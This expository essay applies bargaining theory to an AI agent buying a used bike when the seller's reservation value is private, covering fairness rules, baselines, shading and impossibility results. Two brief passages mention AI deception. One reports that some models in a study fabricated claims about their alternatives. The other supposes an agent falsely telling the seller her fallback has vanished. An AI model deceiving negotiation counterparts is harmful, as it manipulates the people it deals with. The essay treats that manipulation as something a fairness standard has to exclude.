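# Specifying a fair division when the other side's reservation value is private

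## What an equal split is measured from

Bargaining theory, a branch of economics and game theory, studies how parties divide the gain from an agreement that none of them can bring about alone. The simplest case is a sale between two individuals. Over some range of prices, both buyer and seller do better with a deal than without one, and within that range each extra dollar on the price shifts a dollar of gain from the buyer to the seller. The most familiar idea of a fair price is the midpoint of this range. Finding it requires knowing both ends, and each party usually knows only its own.

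Suppose an AI agent is buying a used folding bike from a private seller. The agent's principal, the person whose money it spends, has set a limit of $100. The seller, who is the agent's counterpart in the negotiation, has no use for the bike, but a dealer would pay her $40 for it. The agent does not know about the dealer.

The $100 and the $40 are the two reservation values. A reservation value is the worst price a party would accept rather than walk away, which is a maximum for the buyer and a minimum for the seller. The dealer's offer is the seller's outside option, meaning what she can get elsewhere if she leaves the negotiation. Here the outside option sets her reservation value because keeping the bike is worth nothing to her, but the two can differ. If she still rode the bike occasionally and would rather keep it than sell it for less than $55, her reservation value would be $55, with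 or without the dealer's offer. If she valued the time spent on the trip to the dealer at $10, her reservation value would be $30.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) uses an even simpler example, the sale of a kilogram of rice. The buyer can get it on the open market for $2.00 and the seller can sell it there for $1.00, so any price in between leaves both better off, and $1.50 splits the gain equally.

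The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the two sides get if the talks fail. A fairness rule uses it as the baseline for measuring gains. If payoffs are counted as gains over no deal, the disagreement point of the bike sale is zero for both parties. At a price p, the buyer gains 100 − p and the seller gains p − 40. The two gains add up to $60 whatever the price, and this total is the surplus. A party's surplus share is the fraction of the surplus it receives at the agreed price. At $90, the seller gets $50 of the $60, or 83%.

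One reason to start from disagreement, rather than from zero dollars or last year's price, is that an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any one party can bring about disagreement by refusing (Kıbrıs 2008, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*). Nobody has to accept less than their disagreement payoff, so if a rule prescribed less, someone would turn the deal down. This makes the disagreement point a floor, but it doesn't establish that fairness should be measured from there, which some writers doubt.

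### Three rules and one price

Economists have proposed several rules for choosing among the agreements above that floor. Kıbrıs notes that such a rule can either describe what bargainers will agree on or prescribe an agreement, as an arbitrator might. A fairness standard uses the rule to prescribe.

Write x₁ and x₂ for the two parties' payoffs under an agreement and d₁ and d₂ for their payoffs under disagreement. Write a₁ and a₂ for the best payoff each could get without pushing the other below the disagreement point. The three rules that matter here are these:

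- **Nash:** choose the agreement that makes (x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) as large as possible.
- **Egalitarian:** choose the largest gains for which x₁ − d₁ = x₂ − d₂.
- **Kalai-Smorodinsky:** choose the largest gains for which (x₁ − d₁) / (a₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂) / (a₂ − d₂).

The product rule comes from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). The egalitarian rule, which equalises the gains themselves, goes back to Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977). The last rule, which equalises the fraction each side gets of its best possible gain, comes from Kalai and Smorodinsky's *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975).

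For the bike, the Nash product is (100 − p)(p − 40). At $60 it comes to 40 × 20 = 800, at $70 to 30 × 30 = 900, and at $80 to 800 again. Its slope is 140 − 2p, which reaches zero at p = 70. The egalitarian rule requires 100 − p = p − 40, which also gives 70. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule each side's best possible gain is the whole $60, so the condition is (100 − p)/60 = (p − 40)/60, and the answer is 70 once more. With b for the buyer's reservation value and s for the seller's, all three reduce to

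p = (b + s) / 2 = (100 + 40) / 2 = $70.

The rules agree because they all waste no available gain and treat parties in identical positions identically. Nash proved that his rule is the only one that meets these two conditions and two others: it does not depend on the units in which anyone's payoff is expressed, and its choice stays the same when unchosen agreements are removed. Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to the last condition and replaced it with one which requires that a party not end up worse off if more agreements become possible and the counterpart's best possible payoff stays the same. Kalai's egalitarian rule gives up independence from units because it compares one person's gain directly with another's. Once gains are counted in dollars above disagreement, the buyer and the seller of the bike are in identical positions, so any rule that meets the first two conditions must give $70.

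The rules give different splits when a dollar does not mean the same to both sides. Kıbrıs gives the example of the European Union and a candidate country bargaining over a tariff between 0 and 1, which the candidate wants high and the Union wants low. If both payoffs are linear in the tariff, every rule gives one half. If the candidate is risk-averse, so that its payoff is the square root of the tariff, the Nash rule gives 1/3, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules give 0.38. If both payoffs are linear and one merely doubles the numbers that represent the Union's payoff, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky tariffs stay at one half, but the egalitarian tariff rises to 2/3. In the bike example, a seller with the same risk aversion as the candidate would get $60 under the Nash rule and about $63 under the other two.

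The choice between the rules matters little for a bike, because few people are noticeably risk-averse over sixty dollars, and treating money as payoff does little harm. It matters more for a salary or a lawsuit settlement, where a standard has to state which rule it uses. Once the values are private, the choice matters even when money is treated as payoff.

An equal split is a choice. *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program* (Vartiainen, 2012) shows that without the condition that identical positions get identical treatment, a family of rules remains, in which one side receives a fraction β of a fixed sum and the other receives 1 − β. The fraction represents bargaining power. In a model where the parties take turns making offers and dislike delay, it depends on their patience. As the pause between offers shrinks, each side's share approaches the other side's discount rate divided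 by the sum of the two rates. A seller who is twice as impatient as the buyer would get a third of the surplus, and the bike would sell for $60. That may well be a good forecast for a seller who needs cash by Friday, but a standard that prescribes an equal split would still give that seller half the surplus.

### The price of a wrong guess

The agent knows the buyer's reservation value but not the seller's, so it has to estimate the seller's to aim for an equal split. The seller's value has a weight of one half in the formula, so each $10 of error in the estimate moves the "fair" price by $5.

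| Agent's figure for the seller's value | Price it takes to be an equal split | Seller's actual gain | Seller's actual surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50 | $10 | 17% |
| $20 | $60 | $20 | 33% |
| $40 (correct) | $70 | $30 | 50% |
| $60 | $80 | $40 | 67% |
| $80 | $90 | $50 | 83% |

One agent believes the seller's reservation value is $20, perhaps because it assumes that an old bike fetches little more than scrap. It computes (100 + 20) / 2 and pays $60. By its estimate, the buyer and seller each gain $40, but the seller actually gains $20, a third of the surplus. The agent could sincerely report that it had split the gain equally.

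The price alone does not reveal the mistake, because the Nash rule also prescribes a $60 sale for the risk-averse seller, and the patience model predicts the same price for the impatient one.

The effect of an error on the seller's share depends on the size of the surplus, even though the price moves by only half the error. If the agent's figure for her reservation value is e dollars too low, her share is 1/2 − e / (2 × surplus). An error of $20 on a surplus of $60 reduces her share from a half to a third. Had the buyer's limit been $70, the surplus would have been $30, and the same error would have left her a sixth. When the error exceeds the surplus, the supposedly fair price falls below her reservation value and she refuses, so a scrupulous agent that insists on its "equal split" prevents a deal that would have helped both sides.

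Miceli-Barone and colleagues define two prices to capture this gap. The true Nash price is the midpoint of the two actual reservation values. The expected Nash price replaces any value a party doesn't know with the midpoint of that party's beliefs about it. In their rice scenario, the seller's minimum is between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's maximum is between $2.10 and $3.00. A buyer who knows only the seller's range would use $1.65 as the seller's minimum. If the buyer's own maximum is $2.20, the expected Nash price is about $1.93, which a seller with a minimum of $2.00 has to reject.

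The experiment used five language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. Each model played both buyer and seller over ten cheap groceries, in 80 trials for each state of information. When both sides knew both values, the split was close to even, with buyers taking 50% to 56% of the surplus. When only the seller knew both values, the case closest to the bike sale, buyers took 58% to 70%. When only the buyer knew both, sellers took 62% to 68%.

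Hiding one side's reservation value turned a nearly even division into a lopsided one, and the side whose value was hidden got the smaller share. Game theory predicts the opposite, that the better-informed side captures most of the gain. The opening offers explain the result. The uninformed agents started from their prior guess, and in about two thirds of the trials they opened beyond the point the other side could accept, while the informed agents opened more softly and gave more ground. The agents were models bargaining against copies of themselves over salt and bananas, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other settings.

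Standards of fairness differ in how unequal a split they allow. *From Chats to Markets* (2026), a test of AI agents as buyers and sellers, expresses each side's gain as a fraction of the largest possible total and sets the threshold for a fair and efficient deal at a product of 0.20. An exactly equal split scores 0.25. If a deal wastes nothing, either side's share can be anywhere from about 28% to 72%. The $60 bike deal passes, at 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.22, and would still have passed if the agent had put the seller's value as low as $14. Even so, Claude and GPT-5.4 reached fair and efficient deals only about 8% of the time. Much of the shortfall came from unrealized gains rather than unequal splits. Claude's agreements captured nearly all of the available gain in 21% of cases, and GPT-5.4's in fewer than 15%.

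The buyer's $100 may also be wrong, because an agent typically learns its principal's reservation value from a short conversation. In *Project Swap* (2026), employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sent agents to trade books for them after a chat of about five minutes. An agent's ranking of ten books matched its person's ranking on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented, and less because of how they traded. If the bike is worth only $80 to the principal, the equal split is $60, and an agent that pays $70 has paid $10 too much.

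### Who has to name a fair price

Arbitrators have traditionally used such a rule, and they do not know either side's reservation value unless the parties disclose it. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) reports that AI agents also increasingly act as intermediaries, in areas including supply contracts, radio spectrum, legal disputes and diplomatic coordination. The paper proposes steering these agents directly towards the Nash solution, because the usual method of training them on records of human negotiations does not guarantee that they will reach it.

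A platform that hosts the negotiation, unlike either party, may have both reservation values. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a marketplace of this kind, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, including the sellers' minimum prices. Agents then traded for them without further instructions.

One of the items was a folding bike. The buyer's agent said it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent suggested about $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled at $65. In a parallel run, a weaker model represented the seller, and the same buyer got the bike for $38. If the buyer's true limit was $100 and the seller's minimum was $30, then $65 split the surplus equally, and $38 would have given the seller 11% of it. Both the limit and the minimum are assumptions, and the $100 limit is doubtful because every participant received the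 same $100 budget regardless of what they wanted to buy.

Participants' fairness ratings did not reveal such gaps. On a scale where 4 is neutral, they rated deals made by the stronger model's agents at 4.05 on average and deals made by the weaker model's at 4.06. Yet for the same item, the stronger model's agents got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, in a market where the median price was $12. The participants were a small group of colleagues trading odds and ends. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes larger stakes for suppliers whose big customers automate their purchasing, and reports that weaker seller agents lost up to 14% of their profit compared with negotiations between equally capable agents.

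In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had asked law firms how its agents should negotiate. According to Colliander's Swedish account of the report, *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), two people with knowledge of the talks told the newspaper that the company wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. The work covers haggling over goods, customer service disputes and salary offers. Anthropic has explored the idea of having the user sign a document that confirms the agent's assignment and the rules it must follow. The company is also weighing how often an agent should check back with its user and how suspicious it should be of other agents. Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper.

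Parekh (2026), in *The Art of the AI Deal*, summarises the same report and calls what the company is exploring "negotiation norms". Neither summary defines a reasonable outcome. An equal split of the surplus is one candidate, but an agent told to use it in the bike sale would still need a figure for the seller's reservation value.

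## Choosing the baseline: walk-away value or another starting point

The $70 price for the bike is based on measuring the seller's gain from the dealer's $40, which she could get by walking away. A standard could instead measure her gain from zero, since during the talks she has an unused bike and no money, and treat the dealer's offer only as a minimum. It could also start from the fallback she would have had if the buyer had not interfered with it, or ignore her circumstances and start from the price a competitive market would produce.

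Each baseline requires the agent to know something different. If it uses the walk-away value, it must know the seller's reservation value to the dollar. If it counts from zero, it must know that keeping the bike is worth nothing to her, and it needs to know the dealer's offer only if that offer is high. If it corrects for interference, it must know something about how her fallback came about. If it uses a competitive price, it needs data about other bikes but none about her.

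The case for the walk-away value is that it isolates the value these two people create by trading with each other. The seller gives up $40 when she turns the dealer away, so the first $40 of any price only covers that loss. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark for AI negotiators, likewise looks for deals that beat each side's best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA).

### The dealer's offer as a floor

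Economists have often used outside options as the disagreement payoffs in the Nash rule. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, call this treatment naive. Their strategic analysis predicts that an outside option affects the final deal only if the bargainer who holds it would otherwise leave, a result known as the outside option principle.

The reasoning is easiest to follow in Vartiainen's model of alternating offers. Suppose each round of delay costs both sides 10% of whatever they end up with. The bike is worth $100 to the buyer and nothing to the seller while she still has it, so they are dividing $100. Whoever makes the offer keeps $52.63 and leaves the other $47.37. The other side accepts because refusing would mean waiting a round to claim $52.63, which the delay would reduce to $47.37. As the rounds get shorter, both figures approach $50.

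Now add the dealer. When the agent offers $47.37, the seller can threaten to take the dealer's $40, but carrying out the threat would cost her $7.37, so the agent has no reason to pay more. If the dealer would pay $65, she really would leave, and the agent has to match the $65. With w for the dealer's offer, the two rules are:

- **Walk-away rule:** p = (100 + w) / 2
- **Floor rule:** p = $50 or w, whichever is larger

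| Dealer's offer | Price under the walk-away rule | Price under the floor rule | Seller's surplus share at the floor price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50 | $50 | 50% |
| $20 | $60 | $50 | 38% |
| $40 | $70 | $50 | 17% |
| $50 | $75 | $50 | 0% |
| $65 | $82.50 | $65 | 0% |
| $80 | $90 | $80 | 0% |

Under the floor rule, if the dealer's offer is $50 or less, the agent needs to know only that it is no higher than $50, not its exact size. If the agent guesses $20 when the true offer is $40, it still sets the correct price, whereas the same mistake under the walk-away rule costs the seller $10. Above $50, the floor price moves a full dollar for every dollar of the dealer's offer, so an error changes the price by twice as much as it would under the walk-away rule. The seller also receives nothing beyond what the dealer would have paid.

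The same arithmetic applies to invented offers. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested four small OpenAI models as negotiators and found that some of them fabricated claims about their alternatives. A seller who claims that her dealer's $40 offer is $45 gets $2.50 more under the walk-away rule and nothing more under the floor rule. If she claims $80, she gets $20 more under the walk-away rule and $30 more under the floor rule. Honest effort to improve a fallback can also be wasteful. Under the walk-away rule, finding a dealer who pays $10 more gets the seller $5 more, so she has reason to spend up to $5 on the search even though she will never sell to that dealer.

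The floor rule still requires some private information, because the $50 price depends on the bike being worth nothing to the seller if she keeps it. Suppose a seller won't accept less than $55. If the reason is that she still enjoys riding the bike, both rules give (100 + 55) / 2 = $77.50. If the reason is that a dealer has offered her $55, the walk-away rule still gives $77.50, but the floor rule gives $55. An agent applying the floor rule therefore has to find out why she won't accept less, and a mistake costs either the buyer or the seller $22.50.

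### How well the floor rule predicts

An experiment can distinguish the two rules by giving one side an outside option worth less than half the total. The walk-away rule predicts that the option will raise that side's share, while the outside option principle predicts no change. Binmore and colleagues tested both predictions on people bargaining, and the outside option principle performed well.

Later evidence is less favourable to the theory. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, combined the main variables of earlier experiments in one design: the cost of delay, the outside options, the chance that the talks would end and who moved first. The data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and the bargainers often wasted part of the gain. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and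 players with one seemed to expect this. Even so, behaviour differed more between conditions where the theory predicted a larger difference. This gives some support for using the theory to predict the direction of an effect, but very little for using it to set a price.

The prediction also depends on what pushes the parties to agree. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky distinguish two such pressures in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986). In the model above, the parties want to avoid delay. If they instead fear that the talks will collapse, perhaps because the buyer may lose interest overnight, then the seller would get the dealer's $40 in a collapse, and the predicted price is $70. A private sale between strangers probably involves both pressures. Patience also matters, because a seller twice as impatient as the buyer would get only a third of the $100, and a dealer's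 offer of $40 would then be high enough to bind.

Wickelgren, in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, shows that an outside option can leave a seller worse off when she doesn't know how much the buyer values the good. Buyers with low valuations reveal this by responding slowly. If the seller can break off and sell on the spot market, these buyers have less room to delay, and buyers with high valuations may then no longer accept at once.

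None of this makes $50 fair. An empty threat earns nothing in hard bargaining, but an agent with a fairness standard is supposed to do something other than bargain hard. Someone who favours the floor rule on grounds of fairness needs a separate argument, such as that the buyer and seller create the whole $100 and the dealer contributes nothing. One objection to the rule comes from disagreement point monotonicity, the condition that a party's payoff must rise strictly whenever its disagreement payoff rises. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* shows that, for two parties, only the egalitarian rule satisfies this condition together with Nash's condition about removing unchosen agreements and some standard requirements. If the dealer's offer counts as the seller's disagreement payoff, the floor rule violates monotonicity at every offer below $50. A defender of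 the rule has to reply that an offer the seller would never take up isn't what she gets from disagreement.

### Rewarding the stronger fallback

The best-known objection to the walk-away baseline comes from a footnote in Rawls's *Justice as Fairness* (1958). Rawls was objecting to a 1954 lecture by Richard Braithwaite, who was, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem. Braithwaite used Nash's bargaining problem to divide playing time between two musicians who disturb each other. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather both of them play at once than neither, while Luke, a pianist, prefers silence to both playing. Failure to agree therefore hurts Luke more, and Braithwaite's solution gives Matthew 26 evenings to Luke's 17.

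Rawls then changes the instruments, making Matthew a jazz drummer who does not care whether anyone else is playing and Luke a violinist who plays sonatas. Under the same analysis, Matthew may now play whenever and as often as he likes. Rawls concludes that "to each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness." He traces the error to taking the parties' preferences and relative positions as given. In his own account, people commit themselves to principles for judging complaints before they know which future cases will favour them.

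The bike sale has the same structure. Suppose two sellers offer identical bikes to the same buyer, but one lives near the dealer and the other lives in a town without one. The walk-away rule gives the first seller $70 and the second $50, only because the second has less to fall back on. A better alternative also helps the buyer. If the agent finds an equally good bike elsewhere for $60, the buyer's reservation value drops from $100 to $60 and the price for the second seller drops to $30. An agent that can search thousands of listings in a minute will often have this advantage over a person selling one bike.

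Switching to the floor rule helps only to a limited extent. It pays both sellers $50, but it does so by paying the first seller less. If a dealer offers the first seller $80, the difference returns, because the first seller gets $80 and the second still gets $50. The floor rule also doesn't protect a seller who is in trouble for some other reason. If she has to clear her flat and would otherwise pay $20 to have the bike taken away, keeping it is worth −$20 to her, and both rules set the price at $40.

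The usual reply is that a bargain has to share its own gains fairly but need not repair disadvantages that existed before it. This reply has more support than the prices alone suggest. Before the sale, the seller without a dealer is $40 worse off than the other seller. She gains $50 from the deal while the other seller gains $30, so an equal split halves her disadvantage to $20.

Full repair would mean paying both sellers $70. The buyer would then pay $20 extra for a disadvantage he did nothing to create. The seller could also be worse off, because a buyer with a limit of $60 cannot pay $70, and she would lose a sale that an equal split would have made at $30. An agent that tried to repair disadvantages would also have to decide which ones count, and a conversation about a used bike gives it little information for deciding.

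Rawls's theory gives the reply some support, because its principles are for judging shared practices and its parties "do not make any specific agreement, or bargain". *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes a later passage in which Rawls requires a fair agreement between free and equal persons to eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. This requirement applies to the terms of a whole society, and one buyer can hardly meet it. But a standard for a negotiating agent governs every purchase the agent makes, so it is closer to a practice than to a single sale. If the sellers without a dealer are mostly the poorer ones, the $20 difference becomes a pattern, and whoever writes the standard can no longer treat it as one person's bad luck.

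The reply fails when the disadvantage didn't exist before the negotiation. Suppose the buyer's agent falsely tells the seller that the dealer has closed. She now believes she has no fallback, so $50 looks like an equal split to her. Nash's model can't distinguish this case from an honest negotiation because, as Kıbrıs points out, it treats any two negotiations with the same feasible payoffs and the same disagreement point as the same problem. Critics have objected to this feature. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), a moral theory built on bargaining, excludes such cases by leaving out of the starting point anything the parties gained by coercing or preying on each other.

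A standard can do the same with a short clause that measures the counterpart's gain relative to the fallback she would have had without interference from the agent or its principal. The clause is easy to apply because it concerns only the conduct of the agent's own side. It leaves ordinary inequality between sellers in place, which seems acceptable for bikes but much less so for wages, where weak fallbacks are common and the amounts determine how people live.

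### Fallbacks that nobody knows yet

Sometimes the seller doesn't know her own fallback. Suppose the dealer has told her to bring the bike in, and she and the agent both think the dealer is equally likely to offer $80 or nothing. She and the agent can agree on a price now or wait until she has been to the dealer.

Disagreement point concavity is a central condition in Thomson and Chun's *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (1990). Bossert and Peters, in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (1999), explain that it requires every party to like settling now, based on expected payoffs, at least as much as waiting until the uncertainty is resolved. If a rule fails this condition, at least one party has a reason to delay agreement.

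When payoffs are in money, the walk-away rule passes. The dealer's expected offer is $40, so the price today is $70. If they wait, the price will be $50 or $90, which also averages $70. Under the floor rule, the price today is $50, because $40 is too low to matter. If they wait, it will be $50 or $80, an average of $65, so the seller does better by going to the shop first. *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) derives a family of "linear" rules from conditions about such uncertainty, including both the Nash and egalitarian rules.

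Bossert and Peters assume that bargainers are more pessimistic and judge an uncertain deal by the smallest gain it might bring. A rule is efficient in their sense if no other choice of agreements would raise everyone's smallest gain. They prove that a rule is efficient in this sense exactly when it leaves no available gains unused and moving between any two possible disagreement points never raises one party's gain while lowering another's.

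Suppose there is one case in which the buyer can get an equally good bike for $60 and the seller has no dealer, and a second in which the buyer has found nothing else and the dealer pays $40. The equal split sets the price at $30 in the first case and $70 in the second, so each side gains $30 over walking away in both. The floor rule sets the price at $50 in both cases, so the buyer gains only $10 in the first and the seller gains only $10 in the second. If each side judged the rules by its own worst case, both would choose the equal split. This is only limited evidence for the walk-away rule, because the test itself measures gains from the walk-away value.

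A larger limitation is that these models assume both sides are equally uninformed. Usually the seller has already been to the dealer, and only the agent has to guess. If the agent proposes $70 based on an average, a seller with an $80 offer from the dealer refuses, while a seller with no offer accepts and gains $70 of the $100. The price is then not fair even ex ante, on average over sellers, because the sellers with good offers have left.

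### Values that shift with the question

So far the seller has had one true value, known or not, but experiments on how people price things cast doubt on this. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), gave coffee mugs to half the students in a room. The typical owner wanted about $5.25 to part with a mug, while the typical student without one would pay between $2.25 and $2.75. The mugs were handed out at random, so a difference in taste can't explain the gap. Plott and Zeiler, in *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap* (2005), found that the gap disappeared when they trained their subjects thoroughly and took care over how they asked, so part of it may come from confusion about the task. Someone selling a bike online has usually had no such training and may be confused in the same way.

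The seller owns the bike, so a fair division should use the lowest price she would accept for it. People tend to demand more for something they own than they would pay to buy it. An agent that infers her value from what people like her pay for such bikes will therefore tend to guess too low, and its "equal split" will give the buyer the larger share.

Anchoring is harder to deal with. In "Coherent Arbitrariness" (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec had students write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, say whether they would buy various products at that price, and then state the most they would pay. Students with digits in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found much weaker effects in similar experiments, reported in "On the Robustness of Anchoring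 Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments" (2012), so the size of that difference is not reliable.

Even a weak effect matters here, because the numbers in a negotiation come from the other side. If the agent opens at $20 and the seller then values her bike less, the agent can split the remaining gain equally and still profit from having moved the baseline. The low opening does not change a dealer's written offer of $40, but it may well change what the bike is worth to her if she keeps it, which is the figure the floor rule depends on most. Where a firm outside offer exists, this is a practical reason to prefer the walk-away rule, even though it requires exact figures.

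A standard can limit the problem by using both sides' values from before the first offer. It can also allow a range. If the seller's answer varies between $30 and $50 depending on how she is asked, the equal split could be anywhere from $65 to $75, and an agent that pays $66 has not clearly treated her less fairly than one that pays $74.

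## Asking the counterpart, and why the answers are distorted

The simplest way to find out the lowest price the seller would accept is to ask her. But if the agent then uses her answer to split the surplus equally, she has a reason to overstate it. Suppose her reservation value is the dealer's $40. If she reports $40, the price is (100 + 40) / 2 = $70. If she reports $60, the price is $80 and her gain rises from $30 to $40. Each extra dollar she reports earns her another fifty cents, until her figure passes $100 and the agent makes no deal because it finds no surplus to divide.

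Shading means reporting or offering a value more favourable to oneself than one's true reservation value. How far the seller shades depends on what she knows. If she knew the buyer's limit, she could report $99 and sell for $99.50. If she doesn't know it, each extra dollar she reports also raises the risk of losing the sale. Suppose she thinks the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and expects the agent to report it honestly.

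| Seller's report | Price if the limit is $100 | Chance of a sale | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 (true) | $70 | 60% | $9 |
| $60 | $80 | 40% | $12 |
| $80 | $90 | 20% | $9 |
| $100 | $100 | 0% | $0 |

Her best report is $60. If she reports r dollars, the sale goes through in (100 − r)% of cases, and adding a dollar to her report raises her price by fifty cents in those cases. In another 1% of cases, the extra dollar loses her a sale that would have gained her about r − 40 dollars. The two effects balance when (100 − r) / 2 = r − 40, which gives r = 60. The lie raises her average gain by a third, but it also prevents a third of the sales, and each of those lost sales would have helped both sides.

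### When both sides shade

The buyer has the same incentive in reverse. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), Chatterjee and Samuelson worked out what happens when each side shades its offer and expects the other to do the same. In their game, buyer and seller submit sealed offers. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two, and otherwise they don't trade. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own.

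The textbook case puts both values between 0 and 1, independent of each other and equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. Write v for the buyer's value and c for the seller's. Suppose the buyer's bids rise in a straight line with v, up to a highest bid H. A seller who asks a then sells with a probability proportional to H − a. When she does sell, the average bid is halfway between a and H, so the average price is (3a + H) / 4. She chooses a to maximise

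(H − a) × ((3a + H) / 4 − c),

and the answer is a = 2c/3 + H/3. By the same reasoning, if L is the lowest ask, the buyer's best bid is 2v/3 + L/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with v = 1, so H = 2/3 + L/3. The lowest ask comes from a seller with c = 0, so L = H/3. Solving the two equations gives H = 3/4 and L = 1/4, and the strategies are:

- **Buyer's bid:** 2v/3 + 1/12
- **Seller's ask:** 2c/3 + 1/4

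The bid reaches the ask only if v − c is at least 1/4. Shading therefore prevents every deal with a surplus below a quarter of the range, which is 44% of the deals that would have benefited both sides. These deals have the smallest surpluses, so the share of the total gains lost is smaller. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) puts the gains still realized at 84% of those available.

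On the bike's scale of $0 to $100, the agent bids $75 and the seller asks $51.67. They trade at $63.33, which gives the seller 39% of the surplus. Anyone checking the records would find an equal split of the gap between the two declared values.

The seller comes off worse because the buyer's limit is at the very top of the range, where buyers shade most. The agent understates the buyer's value by $25, while the seller overstates hers by only $11.67. In general, the equilibrium price is two-thirds of the true midpoint plus one-third of the middle of the range, here 2/3 × $70 + 1/3 × $50. This formula hurts sellers when both values are high and helps them when both are low. For example, a seller with a value of $10 who meets a buyer with a limit of $70 gets 56% of the surplus. The two sides gain the same amount on average over all possible pairs, so the rule is fair ex ante, before anyone knows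 the values, but it is almost never fair ex post, given the actual values.

The equilibrium also depends on a threat to walk away that people may not carry out. If the buyer's limit were $60, the agent would bid $48.33 and the seller would ask $51.67. Anyone who knew the formulas could infer a surplus of $20 from those offers, yet the rules oblige both sides to leave. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that 7 pairs in 32 leave a surplus unrealized in this way. If the parties expected a second round after failing to agree, they would make different offers in the first.

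An arbitrator could likewise try to use the formulas to turn the $75 back into $100 and the $51.67 back into $40, and then set the price at $70. This works once, but parties who expect the correction will shade more to offset it. The game also has infinitely many other equilibria, so the 39% figure illustrates how the distortion arises but is a poor forecast for any particular sale.

### The limit on every procedure

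More rounds, a mediator or a cleverer pricing formula might seem likely to recover the lost deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that nothing of this kind can recover all of them. Their theorem assumes that each side knows only its own value, that the two values are independent, and that each can fall anywhere within an interval. The intervals overlap, so neither side can be sure that a deal is worth making. Both sides are risk-neutral. Under these assumptions, no procedure can have all four of the following properties:

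- The bike changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Each side does best by reporting its value honestly, if the other side does.
- Nobody who knows their own value expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider puts in money.

The second property restricts attention to honest procedures, but any limit on them also applies to the equilibria of all procedures, including ordinary haggling, in which hardly anyone is honest. Economists call this the revelation principle. A mediator could ask both sides for their true values in confidence and then make the moves they would have made in the haggling. Honest answers would produce the same result as the haggling, and anyone with a reason to lie to the mediator would already have had a reason to haggle differently, which no one has in equilibrium.

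For honesty to be each side's best strategy and every worthwhile deal to go through, a procedure has to give each side the whole surplus. For the bike, the buyer would pay only the seller's $40 and the seller would receive the buyer's $100, so a third party would have to supply the other $60. Entry fees cannot cover the gap, because a seller whose value is at the top of the range expects no gain from trading and would refuse to pay one. When values are uniform from $0 to $100, the shortfall averages $16.67 per pair. Myerson and Satterthwaite also show that in this uniform case no bargaining procedure does better than the straight-line strategies above, so 84% is the most any procedure can achieve. The maximum differs for other distributions. *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* (2026) cites a result by Liu, Qin, Ren and Wang that the share the best procedure can guarantee is one half.

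The impossibility result depends on each of its assumptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2, with trade only if both agree, completes every worthwhile deal and also splits the gain equally. The impossibility returns if there is any chance, however small, of the values in between. Ausubel and colleagues report that efficient trade may be possible when the two values are correlated, as they probably are for a used bike whose condition matters to both sides. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that it can also be possible with enough risk aversion, or a large enough effect of wealth on what people will pay. That might help with a house or a salary, but is unlikely to with a $70 bike.

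The most useful exception is a deal that everyone knows to be worthwhile. If sellers of such bikes never needed more than $50 and buyers were always willing to pay at least $50, a fixed price of $50 would complete every sale without anyone asking anything, but the seller of our bike would get only $10 of the $60.

With independent private values, no procedure can both elicit honest answers and split the gains equally in every case, even when no deal is in danger. Ausubel and colleagues explain that once a procedure settles which trades take place, the need for honesty fixes each side's expected payoff, apart from a constant. If the seller is certain to sell whatever she says, the average price she faces cannot depend on her answer, because otherwise every seller would give the answer that brought the highest price. But an equal split requires that price to rise by fifty cents for each dollar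 increase in her value. For someone writing a fairness standard, this is a more serious problem than the lost deals the theorem is about.

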